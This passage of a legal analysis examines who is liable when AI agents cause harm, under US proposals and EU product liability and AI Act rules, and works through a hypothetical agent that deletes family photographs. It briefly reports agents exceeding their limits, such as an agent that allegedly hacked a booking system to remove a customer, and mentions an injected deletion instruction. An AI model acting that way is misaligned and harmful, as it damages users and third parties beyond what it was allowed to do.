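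Strict liability helps injured people because they rarely have the traces they would need to prove carelessness. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That inference is less useful when four companies supplied the agent, because the accident may show that someone was careless without showing who. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder. It let the patient sue the doctors, nurses and hospital together and left them to explain what had happened. A court could treat an agent's suppliers the same way, though they may never have worked together as a surgical team does.

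Strict liability still requires deciding who is liable. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Lior thinks frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for hosts and deployers whose choices contributed. In that case, this seems fair if the model was prone to hacking, but less so if the user had removed the agent's restrictions. Strict liability is easiest to justify for a company in OpenAI's position in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI controlled every part of the system and could have declined to run the test. A developer whose model runs inside another company's software has less control over the harm, and strict liability might make it pay for harm caused by permissions it never saw.

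The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability for defective products, including software, but the US Congress has not settled the issue. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, so injured people could bring product liability claims under federal law, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. It covers both developers and deployers, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes.

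The Hugging Face attack prompted tougher proposals in 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that on 30 September a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. Including users matters because a law aimed only at developers would let a deployer remove an agent's restrictions and leave the developer liable. Semafor reported that senators from both parties were also drafting an AI safety bill and that AI labs were commenting on the unpublished text. AB 316 would probably survive if Congress passed the AI LEAD Act, which would override state laws only where they conflict with it.

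## The European Union's product liability rules

US courts are still deciding case by case which of an agent's suppliers an injured person can sue, but the European Union has settled part of this question in legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause to people, even if the manufacturers were careful. It replaces a 1985 directive and ends a long dispute by counting software, including AI, as a product.

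The new rules apply to products that a company first supplies on the EU market, or first puts to commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covered only products released before that day, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

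### Defects, components and control

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Poor quality alone, such as an agent writing dull photo captions, doesn't make a product defective. When judging safety, courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, what they will connect it to, and whether it can learn after its release. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. A supplier would therefore gain little by arguing that its agent acted autonomously, a defense that California's AB 316 rules out.

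The Directive sets no acceptable error rate. A developer could argue that everyone knows language models make mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect a perfect one. An injured person could answer that the public may still expect an agent to keep a copy of what it deletes. The second argument seems stronger, because a manufacturer can add a recycle bin cheaply even if it can't make the model reliable.

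Four definitions determine how the rules apply to an agent's parts:

- A component is any item, physical or not, that someone integrates into a product or connects with it.
- A related service is a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. It counts as a component.
- Manufacturer's control covers the components, updates and changes that the manufacturer supplies, authorizes or consents to. A product also stays within this control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates.
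- A substantial modification is a change that product safety rules treat as substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, it is a change in performance, purpose or type that the original risk assessment didn't foresee and that creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or raises the risk.

The table applies these definitions to an agent. Courts haven't yet tested them.

| Part | Likely status | What could change it |
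|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | Component of the agent | The user connects a different model without the agent manufacturer's consent |
| Agent framework | Component of the agent | Its own developers are liable only if they supply it commercially |
| Cloud service | Component, if the manufacturer includes it and the agent needs it | The user connects a storage account of their own choice |
| Deployer's configuration | Ordinary use of the product | The deployer substantially modifies the agent and then supplies it or puts it into service |

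A manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. So if a user links an agent to an outside storage service and that service loses the files, the agent's manufacturer might not be liable for the service's defect. The service's manufacturer could be, because the service's software is also a product.

A business that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, but one that only uses an agent generally doesn't. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft letters to clients. Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria, also regards tools made purely for personal use as outside the rules because they never reach the market. Building a tool for its own use is riskier for a business, because the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for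 their own use, and the first commercial use can count as putting it into service. A hotel that built its own agent to run the heating could be liable as a manufacturer if the agent injured a guest.

An update can bring an older agent under the new rules. If a company updates a 2025 chat assistant so that it can delete files, that may count as a substantial modification, which would make the assistant a new product in law from the date of the update. Replacing the model with a slightly better one probably wouldn't count, especially if the original risk assessment covered upgrades.

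### What an injured person has to prove

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The damage must also be of a kind that the Directive covers:

- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that serves only professional purposes;
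- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves qualify for compensation under these rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. A consumer whose agent pays a hotel $40,000 instead of $400 therefore can't recover the difference under these rules.

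Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. The law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) calls the disclosure requirement a significant change for countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

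A disclosure order covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A consumer who sues only the company that sold the agent might therefore not obtain the model developer's logs. A company that routinely deletes its traces after 30 days may also have nothing left to disclose.

The Directive also tells courts to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them.

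| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what they can't prove is likely |

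The last presumption could help claimants most in cases involving agents. According to the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's inner workings or how they make the case difficult to prove. In the attribution experiments, even the best methods often missed the faulty step in natural failures, which supports a claimant's argument that the case is difficult to prove. But a low standard of proof may lead courts to blame a sound product, so the defendant's right to rebut the presumption is important.

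### An agent deletes the family photographs

Suppose that in February 2027 Marta, who lives in Germany, subscribes to a new photo-sorting agent from a Dutch software company. The agent uses an American developer's commercial model and an open-source framework. Marta asks it to remove duplicate photos from her laptop, and it permanently deletes 9,000 family photographs, most of which had no duplicate. She has no backup, and a specialist charges €3,000 to recover what they can.

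Marta's easiest claim is against the Dutch company, which manufactured the agent. The agent deleted unique photographs when she asked it to remove duplicates. That looks like an obvious malfunction, and lost files are the typical result, so she might win without reading the trace. If she had asked it to "clean up" her photographs, a malfunction would be less obvious, and she would probably need the company to disclose the agent's instructions and tool calls.

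The Dutch company is liable for defective components it integrated, even if the defect is in the model. A liability cap in its terms doesn't bind Marta. If an attacker had hidden the deletion instruction in a caption, the company would be just as liable for a defective agent. In countries that allow the defense, it could argue that the defect was undiscoverable given the most advanced scientific knowledge available. That would be hard to show here, because developers have already published examples of agents deleting the wrong data.

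Marta's own fault could reduce her compensation, for instance if she ignored an update that would have prevented the deletion. It is less clear whether clicking "approve" would count as fault. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse through lack of concentration, so a company that relies on an approval screen should expect some users to click without reading, as many of Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done.

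She can also sue the American developer, but only if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The presumption about the agent doesn't prove that the model was defective. The developer could argue that the real defect was the Dutch company's decision to allow permanent deletion, since component manufacturers have a defense when the fault lies in the design of the finished product. Because the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative could also be liable.

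Whether she can sue the framework's developers depends on how they supply it. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers wrote the framework, only the Dutch company is liable for its bugs. A company that publishes a framework to attract customers for its paid services is harder to classify. Charging nothing doesn't by itself exempt the company, since the Directive covers free products supplied commercially. Januschewsky also thinks the business context matters more than the price.

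An app store that only distributed the agent would probably owe Marta nothing, because the Dutch manufacturer is easy to identify. A distributor is liable only when the claimant can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request.

Marta's €3,000 recovery bill counts as a material loss. If she could have restored the photographs from a free backup, she would have lost nothing that the Directive compensates. Compensation for the sentimental value of the missing photographs depends on national law. In Germany, section 253 of the Civil Code generally limits compensation for non-material loss to harms such as bodily injury, so she may recover the specialist's fee but nothing for the missing photographs.

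### Who pays in the end

If the Dutch company and the American developer are both liable, their liability is joint and several, which means Marta can collect the whole €3,000 from either. The one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. If a court assigned 60% of the responsibility to the Dutch company and 40% to the developer, the Dutch company could pay Marta the full amount and claim €1,200 from the developer.

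Liability caps in suppliers' contracts could prevent much of that recovery when many people suffer the same harm. Suppose a faulty model causes 1,000 customers the same loss, totalling €3 million, and the Dutch company pays the developer €50,000 a year.

| Whom the customers sue | Dutch company bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch company, with no cap on recourse | €1.8 million | €1.2 million |
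| Dutch company, with recourse capped at a year's fees | €2.95 million | €50,000 |
| Developer, with full recourse against the Dutch company | €1.8 million | €1.2 million |

Under the Directive, companies cannot use such caps against injured people, but national law largely determines what companies can recover from each other. If the cap is valid, which company the customers sue could therefore shift more than €1 million between the two companies. An indemnity in the developer's contract could shift even more to the Dutch company.

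The Directive's one special rule on recourse lets a manufacturer that integrates a component from a small or very small software company agree with that company not to seek reimbursement from it. Injured people can still sue the software company. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and that the German government considered existing contract law sufficient.

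If volunteers wrote the faulty framework, the Dutch company can't recover anything from them under the Directive. This gives it a reason to test free components before selling them, much as the Cyber Resilience Act's due diligence duty does. A company that chooses a free framework over a commercial one therefore saves the license fee but loses a party that might share the cost of compensation.

### When the victim is a company

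If the deleted photographs belonged to a wedding photography company, the company would have no claim under the Directive, even if the agent, the mistake and the recovery bill were the same. Only natural persons can claim, and data used professionally isn't covered. A self-employed photographer is a natural person, but their claim would still fail because they used the files for work.

A consumer's claim for lost data can also fail if the data was used partly for work. If Marta had used some of her family pictures in her work as a designer, she couldn't claim for those files. The rule for physical property is more generous and covers a laptop used for both work and family life. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. It does that, but it also makes the outcome depend on a distinction between work and personal files that many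 people don't make when they save them.

The Directive would not cover PocketOS even if its database had been in Europe, nor would it cover the wholesaler whose agent deleted current orders. The usual argument for leaving out businesses is that they can negotiate contracts and buy insurance, but companies this small have little bargaining power.

### The AI Act's duties along the supply chain

The EU's AI Act regulates companies before harm occurs and gives injured people no right to compensation. Under the Act, a provider is a company or person that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a company or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. In the photograph example, the Dutch company is the agent's provider and the American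 developer is the model's provider. Marta is neither a provider nor a deployer.

Most of the Act's supply-chain duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 25 makes a deployer take on the provider's duties in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
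- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that used a general office agent to rank job applicants could become a provider in this last way. The original provider would then have to cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. This exception protects providers when customers use a system in unexpected ways, but it also lets them avoid the duty by adding a clause to their terms.

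A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and help it will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Under a separate article, developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them documentation of what the models can and can't do. Many open-source models are exempt from this requirement. Such documentation could affect recourse after an accident. If the American developer had warned that its model confuses similar files, the Dutch company would find it harder to blame the model for a deletion that a recycle bin would have made harmless.

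The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). An amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 25. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, 2 August 2028.

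Until then, the AI Act will help claimants less than the Product Liability Directive seems to suggest. Under the Directive's recitals, the lack of a legally required logging function is grounds for presuming that a product is defective. The AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but that duty is among those postponed, and a photo-sorting agent wouldn't be high-risk anyway.

### What national fault law still has to cover

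The Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped claimants under national fault rules by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

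National law therefore governs claims over the wedding company's lost photographs, a consumer's misdirected payment, and most claims against a deployer that was careless but didn't manufacture anything. The Product Liability Directive leaves these claims intact, but its disclosure rules and presumptions don't apply to them. Countries differ on when careless companies must compensate purely financial losses, so the same mistake by an agent could lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

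The Directive also leaves a gap for harm during testing, because a manufacturer has a complete defense if it has neither put its product on the market nor put it into service. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face would raise that problem, and the victim would also be a company. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes harm before commercial release in its discussion of renewed liability legislation.

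In October, members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal. Stanciuc reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake", and that Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a new law covering testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act don't compensate the people or companies an agent has harmed. A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet applied the new Directive, so nobody knows how many victims it will leave without a remedy.

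### Late countries and business objections

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria still had only a ministry draft when Januschewsky checked on 4 December. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed start in Sweden, about three weeks after the deadline.

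The delay matters because consumers normally can't invoke a directive directly against a private company. In a country that is late, they would have to rely on the existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can, or perhaps seek compensation from the state for failing to act.

National versions of the Directive also differ. Freeman and colleagues note that Finland's draft doesn't let manufacturers argue that a defect was scientifically undiscoverable, while Germany's does. Finland and Sweden also proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption. The Directive permits countries to vary the undiscoverable-defect defense, but Reed Smith points out that it doesn't expressly permit them to lower the threshold for the presumption. Courts may have to decide whether countries can lower it.

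The DIHK, the association of German chambers of industry and commerce, has objected to the rules on proof, arguing that the government's draft went further than the Directive required and would create disproportionate paperwork. The Directive already addresses part of this objection by limiting disclosure to what is necessary and letting defendants rebut every presumption. But a small software company may still have to keep detailed test records for years, since claimants normally have up to ten years after a product's release to sue.

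Companies also can't yet predict when the presumptions will apply. The Directive provides for a public database of appeal judgments, which should eventually help. Until appeal courts decide the first cases, a company selling an agent in Europe will have to guess what a judge will regard as an obvious malfunction.
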